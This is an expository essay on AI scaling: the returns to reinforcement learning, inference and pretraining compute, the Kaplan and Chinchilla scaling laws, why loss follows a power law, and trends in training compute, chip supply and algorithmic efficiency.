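Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently. He started from OpenAI's charts for o1. Giving o1 100 times as much compute to think about each question, known as inference compute, raised its accuracy on a maths contest from about 20% to 80%. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement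 learning compute. This estimate fits a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, where accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. If matching one such step takes 1,000 times more inference compute, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, then matching it through reinforcement learning takes 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

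The last figure depends heavily on a rough estimate of how much inference extra training can replace. Ord cites Jones for the factor of 1,000, but in Hex a tenfold increase in training replaced only about a 15-fold increase in inference. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in training would replace a 225-fold increase in inference, and the million would shrink to about 50,000, which is still enormous.

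Ord's point about total training compute is stronger. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In a later version of the paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord still expected "another jump or two" from a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase before more gains would require much more total compute.

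The strongest objection came from a commenter in the online discussion of *How well does RL scale*, who argued that extra thinking eventually stops helping any given model, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. If so, no amount of inference compute would let a model without that training catch up, and an exchange rate between training and inference compute misses the main benefit of training. Ord agreed that training lets models make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example, but replied that someone must pay for that reasoning every time they use the model. This is right about cost, but the exchange rate still doesn't work for problems that the earlier model could never solve.

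Another commenter, Jacob, questioned Ord's explanation for the poor returns. Ord had linked them to a point from an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, that pretraining provides information with every token, while reinforcement learning may give one verdict on a long answer. Jacob pointed out that a constant disadvantage shifts a curve on a logarithmic compute axis without making it flatter. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows.

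Longer answers could increase the compute needed for each training step. Answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. Jacob guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would eventually take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, rather than a million times more. Ord conceded that the information argument didn't fully explain the slope.

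All these estimates assume that the slope is fixed, but the experiments by Khatri and Shen and their colleagues give reason to doubt that. Developers also don't have to put one model through a million-fold increase. They can start again with a better method or a better-pretrained model, so the length of tasks that the best models complete could keep doubling even while each training run levels off.

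## How performance depends on compute

A developer who starts again with a better-pretrained model has to pay for the extra pretraining. One training curve can't show how much a bigger budget would improve the model, because the developer would normally spend it on a larger model as well as on longer training. Researchers therefore train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, record the final loss of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes how a developer can use a scaling law to forecast the loss of one very expensive run from many cheap ones.

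For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue.

### Measurements from 2017 to 2022

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error depends on the amount of training data in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification on subsets of data that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and looked for the best model size for each subset. In all four fields, the error fell as a power law once the training set was large enough. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, below the theoretical 0.5 or 1.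 Halving the error takes about ten times as much data for speech recognition, where the exponent was 0.30, and about 39,000 times as much for predicting words, where it was 0.066.

Changing the network's design or training method moved the whole curve up or down but left the slope almost unchanged. Small models also stopped improving beyond a certain amount of data. For a speech model with 1.7 million weights, that was about 170 hours of audio, and for one with 6 million weights, it was about 860 hours.

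*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the measurements to model size and compute. The team at OpenAI trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion weights on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When the other two factors weren't limiting performance, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute exponent means that halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves had to flatten before reaching zero, but they saw no sign of flattening and left the irreducible loss out of their formulas.

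They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would grow 5.5-fold and the training text only 1.8-fold. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a small model can't represent enough and a large one is trained on too little text. The way this best size changed with compute implied that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

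DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on Kaplan using the same schedule for shrinking the step size in every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Another cause may be whether model size includes the weights that represent the vocabulary. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer networks and got roughly Hoffmann's answer when they counted those weights. When they left them out, as Kaplan had, the best model size grew with compute about as fast as Kaplan had found.

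### The best split of a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula:

L(M, D) = E + A/M^α + B/D^β

Here M is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Training a network with M weights on D tokens takes about C = 6MD operations. Kaplan counts two operations per weight to run each token through the network (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

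With a fixed budget, D = C/(6M), so a larger model leaves less compute for text. The best size is the one where shifting the budget slightly in either direction no longer helps. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to M to zero gives

αA/M^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more weights would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Replacing D with C/(6M) and solving for M gives

M = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

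The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Since MD = C/6, the best amount of text grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both A/M^α and B/D^β fall at the same rate, so the reducible loss follows

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues reported exponents of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but their fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) discovered the problem after reconstructing 245 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Error margins as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 runs. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gave exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, and it agreed with the 20 tokens per weight used to train Chinchilla.

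Novikov rounds the exponents for model size and data to 0.34 each. The compute exponent is then 0.34 × 0.34/0.68 = 0.17, and model size and data each grow as the square root of compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.17), or about 59, times as much compute. The table starts from Chinchilla, for which the corrected fit gives an irreducible loss of 1.82 and a reducible loss of 0.157.

| Reducible loss | Total loss | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Compute (FLOP) | Model size and data, each multiplied by |
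|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.157 | 1.97 | 1 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1 |
| 0.078 | 1.90 | 59 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.7 |
| 0.039 | 1.86 | 3,480 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 59 |
| 0.020 | 1.84 | 205,000 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 453 |

The first halving of the reducible loss takes 58 extra Chinchilla budgets, the second about 3,400 and the third about 202,000. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training budget of Meta's Llama 3 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the first halving requires. After all three halvings the total loss is only 7% lower, since most of it is irreducible.

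The factor of 59 is sensitive to the exponents. Hoffmann's original values give 88, and the corrected ones give 49. Kaplan's factor of a million is much larger mainly because it refers to halving the *total* loss, including the irreducible part. Barkeshli and colleagues show that ignoring the irreducible part can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

### How well the formula has held up

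Barkeshli and colleagues also tested whether exponential decay fits the losses of two-layer networks trained on ordinary text better than a power law does. They let both curves level off at a floor. The power law's mean squared error was 11 times smaller when they varied model size, and 53 times smaller when they varied the amount of text.

They are less happy with the formula that combines the two. Replacing it with a flexible curve fitted by a small neural network almost halved the prediction error on the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, and the data exponent seemed to vary with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. But the compute exponent hardly changed, and was 0.16 when they didn't use Hoffmann's formula at all.

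Other recent papers have adjusted the shape of the curve. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's formula with Hoffmann's. On one large set of runs, this cut the error for larger models by about two-thirds but barely improved the most distant forecasts. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) lets the slope change gradually with scale. Fitted to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion weights, its curve predicted the losses of the larger models with an average error of 0.79%, compared with 1.34% for a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight bend in their own data, so 0.17 is probably an average slope rather than a fixed one.

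*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that small errors in the slope also cause larger forecast errors the further the curve is extrapolated. If the true exponent is 0.16 instead of 0.17, the forecast reducible loss is 7% too low at 1,000 times the measured compute and 13% too low at a million times. But none of these corrections comes close to making the curve exponential.

### Why the curve is a power law

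A long list of rare situations can produce a power law, as in the toy learners of Novikov and Hutter, but so can the spectrum of the data, which describes how much of the variation each pattern accounts for. In photographs, broad areas of light and dark account for much more than fine texture does. Suppose that the kth strongest pattern adds k^(−1.5) to the loss until the model learns it, and that a model with M weights can learn only the M strongest. The loss from the remaining patterns is then roughly proportional to M^(−0.5), so halving it takes four times as many weights.

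Another explanation uses the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Suppose a model divides the space of examples into M small regions and fits a flat surface in each. With d dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions. The error of a flat surface shrinks with the square of the width, so a squared-error loss shrinks with the fourth power, or as M^(−4/d). With 12 dimensions, the loss falls as M^(−1/3), so a model 4,096 times as large has a sixteenth of the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious smooth space to divide up.

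Another explanation is based on composition. Sentences consist of phrases and phrases of words, and some rules for combining them are far more common than others. If the frequencies of these rules follow a power law, so can the loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the data exponent from measured properties of real text instead of an invented grammar. According to Liu and Gore's *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the predicted values of 0.14 to 0.19 match the early part of training, but later training follows a steeper curve.

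All these accounts trace the power law in the loss to some structure in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested data without that structure. They trained small language models to predict the next step of random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data. So the loss can follow a power law without one in the data, though a power law in the data may still be enough to produce one.

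Liu and Gore argue that the cause lies in the language models themselves. A model's last step turns scores into probabilities, and as its predictions become more confident, the slope that drives further learning shrinks. They calculate that this makes the loss fall as the inverse cube root of training time. A network also stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which adds an error proportional to 1/width. Averaging across layers reduces their individual errors but leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. The number of weights, M, grows as width squared times depth, so in a well-proportioned network width and depth each grow as the cube root of M.

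Both exponents are then 1/3 and the compute exponent is 1/6, so each halving takes 64 times as much compute. Runs from the Chinchilla and Farseer model families fit these values well. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary, they found values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models from another family. They present the theory as a hypothesis and say that the evidence on width and depth from that family is weaker.

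If they are right, better methods will mostly lower the constants in the formula rather than change the exponents, much as Hestness and colleagues found. But with an exponent of 1/6, reducing the constant by 10% helps as much as nearly doubling the compute.

The exponents change outside language. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports α = 0.81 and β = 0.57 for models trained on data from individual biological cells. The compute exponent is then 0.33, so halving the reducible loss takes only about eight times the compute. This is consistent with Liu and Gore, who allow for other exponents in other classes of models, but it means that the factor of 59 applies to language models rather than to machine learning in general.

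### Compute spent while answering

A model also uses compute every time it answers. Kaplan counts about two operations per weight per token, so Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per weight is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users train smaller models for longer.

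In the formula, the two reducible terms are equal at the best split when α = β = 0.34. Halving the model raises the first term by 27%, so the second must fall by 27% to keep the loss the same, which takes 2.5 times as much text. The smaller model takes 24% more compute to train but half as much per token to run. Its total compute becomes lower once it has processed about 1.4 times as many tokens for users as the larger model would have needed for training.

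A developer can also let a model think for longer, which gave o1 its logarithmic gains on the maths contest, or let it attempt a problem repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 10% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance that the problem is still unsolved after k independent attempts is 0.9^k, which decays exponentially, halving about every 6.6 attempts.

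Averaged over many problems, the share that a model leaves unsolved usually doesn't fall exponentially with the number of attempts. If the problems' chances of being solved on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), the same power law as in Murre and Chessa's average of fast and slow learners. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the unsolved share can't fall below the share they make up.

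### The logarithm of resources

In a February 2025 essay called *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of what its developer spends on training and running it. In the long run, the loss improves more slowly than that. If it fell logarithmically, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce it by the same amount. With an exponent of 0.17, each tenfold increase instead leaves 68% of the reducible loss, so the first three remove 32%, 22% and 15% of the starting amount.

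But if a model's score is the number of times its reducible loss has halved, the score is exactly a logarithm of compute, and rises by one point each time compute increases 59-fold. Whether Altman's claim is true therefore depends on the unit of intelligence, which he doesn't specify.

Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* contrasts these poor returns with the rapid progress made each year. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, report compute exponents of about 0.05 to 0.15 for a wide range of models. Halving the error takes about 100 times the compute at an exponent of 0.15, and about a million times at 0.05. They cite a warning by Neil Thompson and colleagues that compute demands on this scale could become a major obstacle to progress.

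A small drop in loss can make a large practical difference, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to usefulness. For example, the corrected formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses of 2.00 and 1.97, a difference of little more than 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. The gains were uneven, and Chinchilla did worse in college mathematics. On the whole, though, loss and ability move together. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on repeated and on paraphrased text, and the models' abilities fell on a single, sometimes steep, curve when plotted against loss.

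Altman's essay also claims that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, but it gives no measurements of this. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, and intelligence were the logarithm of compute, value would grow as a power law in compute rather than exponentially.

Measured returns to compute alone are not exponential, even where performance rises steeply or a modest drop in loss makes a model much more useful. If growth were exponential, every additional 10^25 FLOP, say, would multiply ability by the same factor. In Hex, the odds of winning followed a power law and grew faster than compute, as compute to the power of 1.25. But adding a second batch of compute equal to the first multiplies those odds by 2.4, a third batch by 1.7 and a fourth by 1.4. Language models have far smaller exponents, so their factors are closer to 1 from the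 start.

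## How fast compute and algorithms have improved

Each halving of a language model's reducible loss takes about 59 times as much compute, so a developer who wants steady progress must keep multiplying compute or find methods that need less of it. Developers have done both since about 2010. The growth in compute is fairly well documented up to 2025, but researchers still disagree about the growth in efficiency.

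### Estimating the compute behind a model

Few developers publish their training compute, so researchers usually estimate it. One way is to count the operations training requires, which for language models is about six per weight per token. The other is to multiply the speed of the hardware by how long it ran. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

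The hardware method depends on how much of its top speed a chip reaches in practice, which outsiders seldom know. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed 10%, and often guessed the type of chip from the year of publication. If a chip ran at 40%, an estimate that assumed 10% would be a quarter of the true figure. The paper counted only the final training run, because developers rarely disclose how much compute went into experiments and failed attempts.

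The evidence can be even weaker for secretive companies. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments by Anthropic suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Its estimate was 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on comparisons with other models and labeled it "speculative".

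Errors of this size matter less for a long trend than for a single model. Compute that grows fourfold every year grows about a million-fold in ten years, so overestimating the last model's compute threefold would raise the calculated growth rate only from fourfold to about 4.5-fold a year.

### From 3.4 months to about six

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold per year. The paper made this trend widely known, but its data covered only about 15 models and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used an unusual amount of compute to play against itself.

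Jaime Sevilla and co-authors collected data on 123 models going back to the early 1950s for Epoch AI's 2022 study. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts on chips double about every two years. After that, as researchers turned to deep learning (neural networks with many layers), the doubling time fell to about six months. They also identified a separate group of very large models, which big companies had been building since about 2015. These used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other models of the same year, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

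Over six years, a quantity grows about 4,100-fold if it doubles every six months, and 2.4 million-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

By May 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many estimates and recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year. Its analysis also shows how far the answer depends on which models one includes and when one starts:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
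| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo programs | 2018 to 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| All notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | 2020 to 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

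A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has over 1,000 citations or it set a record on a well-known test. Including just two AlphaGo programs makes growth in compute among the largest models look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Language models started with far less compute than other kinds of AI. Their compute grew at almost the rate OpenAI reported in 2018 until around 2020, when they caught up with the largest models and growth slowed to the field's usual rate.

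Across all notable models, neither a change in growth rate nor an accelerating curve fitted training compute reliably better than a plain exponential. A slowdown around 2018 did fit clearly better for the ten largest models. Epoch AI suggests that early developers could increase compute quickly because their experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, but it isn't confident in this explanation.

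The recommended rate of 4 to 5 times a year also roughly fits the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. At the recommended rate, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4, released that month, is estimated to have taken 2 × 10^25. A forecaster in 2020 would have been much less certain, because the data up to then gave growth of 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, depending on the choice of models. Those rates predict between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

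### Whether the growth has slowed

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times the compute used for GPT-3, an average increase of 4.3 times a year between the two models.

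The growth therefore held up until mid-2025. Growth since then is less clear, because an average over six years can hide a recent change. At a growth rate of five times a year, the record should have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. But data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on companies to publish the training compute of each of their models.

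A newer model doesn't always need a larger training run. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on the training that follows pretraining. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

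Outsiders can follow the world's total supply of AI chips more easily, since chip companies report their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed by that of the H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100s. The total is based on the chips' specified speeds, not their speeds in use, and includes chips that buyers haven't yet installed.

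Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

The slowdown is clearer in sales. The combined power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but only about 2.5-fold per year from 2024. If that rate continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The current pace is also close to the 2.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI had estimated for the total power of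 Nvidia's chips from 2019.

Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips partly because the leading developers took a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At Emberson's rate, the world total grew about elevenfold in the same time. A company can't increase its share forever, though OpenAI still had only about 10% to 15% of the compute in operation.

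### More chips, longer runs and cheaper computing

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the number of chips in a frontier run rose by a factor of 1.69, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Together, these multiply compute by 3.6 a year. The direct estimate is 4.2, and the two differ because each part is missing data for different models. Developers may also have kept their chips slightly busier each year, but Epoch had data on this for only 22 models.

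On a logarithmic scale, where the parts add instead of multiplying, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. These estimates depend on the sample. Among the five largest models at each date, more chips account for 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the yearly growth factor for chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6.

Training compute has grown both because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more computing. The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold per year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Together, these increases would multiply compute by about 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters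 of the growth and cheaper computing for a quarter. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same period, but Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

Chip performance per dollar doesn't improve smoothly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, the average is again about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power after nine years.

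According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending covers everything from research to serving customers.

### Mistaking compute for performance

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, repeated OpenAI's figure that the compute used to train AI doubles every 3.4 months. Readers can easily shorten this to "AI doubles every 3.4 months", which sounds like a claim about ability. Comparisons with Moore's law make this mistake more likely. A company can double its training compute by renting the same chips for twice as long, but Moore's law describes what engineers can fit on a chip, so the comparison makes a shorter doubling time look like faster technical progress.

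Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports the Index's 2025 figures correctly. Training compute was doubling about every five months, the size of language-model datasets every eight months, and the electricity needed for training every year. These figures measure inputs to training rather than what the models can do.

Language model performance improves much more slowly than compute grows. Under the scaling law for language models, which has a compute exponent of 0.17, doubling the compute leaves 89% of the reducible loss. A full year of growth at the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, which multiplies compute by 11.5, would leave 66%.

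### Measuring better algorithms

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare how much compute two models needed to reach the same result. If a model from 2019 needed 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and one from 2022 needed 10^20, the compute required fell by a factor of ten, halving about every 11 months. Researchers had made such comparisons for image recognition by 2020.

Two published language models rarely have exactly the same loss, so Anson Ho and co-authors used a statistical method in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected results from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each weight and each token counts for more every year. In simplified form it is

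L = E + A/(M·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

where t is the date in years, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make weights and tokens go further. A developer can then keep the loss constant while shrinking the model by a factor of e^(gt) and the text by e^(ht). Since compute is proportional to M times D, the compute needed falls as e^(−(g+h)t), which is exponential decay.

Ho and co-authors found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. Over 11 years, the gain would be about 700-fold at the slow end of that interval and almost 90 million-fold at the fast end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a total gain of 22,000-fold from the same work, or a halving about every nine months.

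The formula assumes that progress is exponential in time. It estimates algorithmic progress indirectly, as the improvement that model size and data can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth left over after they account for labour and capital.

An estimate calculated as a remainder also includes any errors in the rest of the formula. Newer models were usually larger too, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of size. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argued that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold. If the gain were 2,200-fold instead of 22,000-fold, the compute needed would have halved about every 12 months instead of every nine.

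### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and replaced its improved parts one at a time with older versions. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

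The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for replacing the older LSTM network with a Transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that other published inventions added less than a further tenfold, so the known improvements on small models came to less than 100-fold in total.

They then trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million weights and Transformers with up to about 29 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated that the gap was 77 times at 2017 compute levels, more than the 60 times that Ho and co-authors had attributed to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

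The gap widens because the Transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute. If the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−p) for the LSTM and C^(−q) for the Transformer, with q larger than p, then the Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(p/q) to match an LSTM trained with compute C, so the gain grows as C^(1−p/q). If p were 0.12 and q 0.16, the gain would grow as C^0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. If p and q were equal, the gain would stay constant.

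Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that used older parts and found that the slopes were almost equal. This fits the finding by Hestness and colleagues that better designs lower the whole error curve without making it steeper, but the move from LSTMs to Transformers seems to be an important exception.

The gains from dividing compute better between model size and training data also depended on scale. Kaplan's advice to spend most extra compute on larger models wasted little at the sizes Kaplan had tested, but more at larger ones. At 2023 compute levels, switching to Hoffmann's split reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

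Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM by 2023. The Transformer contributed 352-fold, and together with the better split it made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Their total falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Better ways of dividing text into tokens (perhaps 1.7-fold) and of selecting data (up to threefold) might fill most of this gap, but the researchers left both out of the total because the estimates were so uncertain.

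The experiments support the direction of this result better than its exact size. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 6,000 times as many as the largest Transformer in these tests, so a small error in the measured slopes could greatly change the figure of 352. Researchers also don't know how many developers followed Kaplan's advice.

### Why multiplying the rates is an assumption

Researchers usually calculate effective compute as A·T, where T is training compute and A is the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A 22,000-fold efficiency gain over 11 years averages about 2.5-fold per year. If A grows at that rate and T grows fivefold per year, effective compute grows 12.5-fold per year. This calculation assumes that A is the same for models of all sizes.

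If A depends on scale, it can grow without any new invention. In the example where the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.25, if training compute grows 4.1-fold per year, the measured gain over an LSTM rises by 42% a year even if researchers discover nothing. Compared with the first Transformer, there is no gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that in real measurements, too, algorithmic progress can look exponential against one starting model and zero against another.

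The assumption matters most for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing. Under the usual formula, A would keep rising by 42% a year, but in the example A would stop rising too, because all of that progress came from using an old invention at a larger scale. A developer with a small budget would also gain much less from better algorithms than one at the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this as a rise in the exponent of the scaling law, which acts as a larger multiplier for models with more compute.

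*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers an extreme alternative in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where A measures the quality of algorithms and T measures compute. Suppose A is 100. When T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling A changes nothing because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithm. When T is 1,000, capability is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, and doubling A doubles it. The paper uses this formula to show how a sudden improvement in algorithms could have little effect until developers had enough compute to use it.

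The same paper also suggests that past data may underestimate how much progress is possible without more compute. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If they had expected a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for methods that help small models.

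## How growing compute turns into progress over time

A scaling law gives the loss for each amount of compute. If compute grows at a known rate, the same law also gives the loss in each year. Suppose the reducible loss R is a power law in compute, R = A·C^(−a), and compute grows exponentially from a starting value C₀, so that C = C₀·e^(gt), where t is the time in years and g the growth rate. Substituting the second formula into the first gives

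R = A·C₀^(−a)·e^(−agt)

Time appears only in the exponent, so the reducible loss decays exponentially, with a half-life of ln 2/(ag) years. Returns to compute still diminish, but compute grows fast enough that the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction each year.

With the language-model exponent of 0.17 and compute growing fivefold a year (g = ln 5, or about 1.61), the half-life is about 2.5 years, the time compute takes to grow 59-fold. If better algorithms also triple the effective compute per operation each year, total effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the half-life falls to about 1.5 years.

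These illustrative rates are close to the measured ones. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has also grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ho and co-authors estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 5 to 14 months, which would put the half-life between 1.2 and 1.9 years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a rate it calls conservative. That gives a half-life of 1.8 years.

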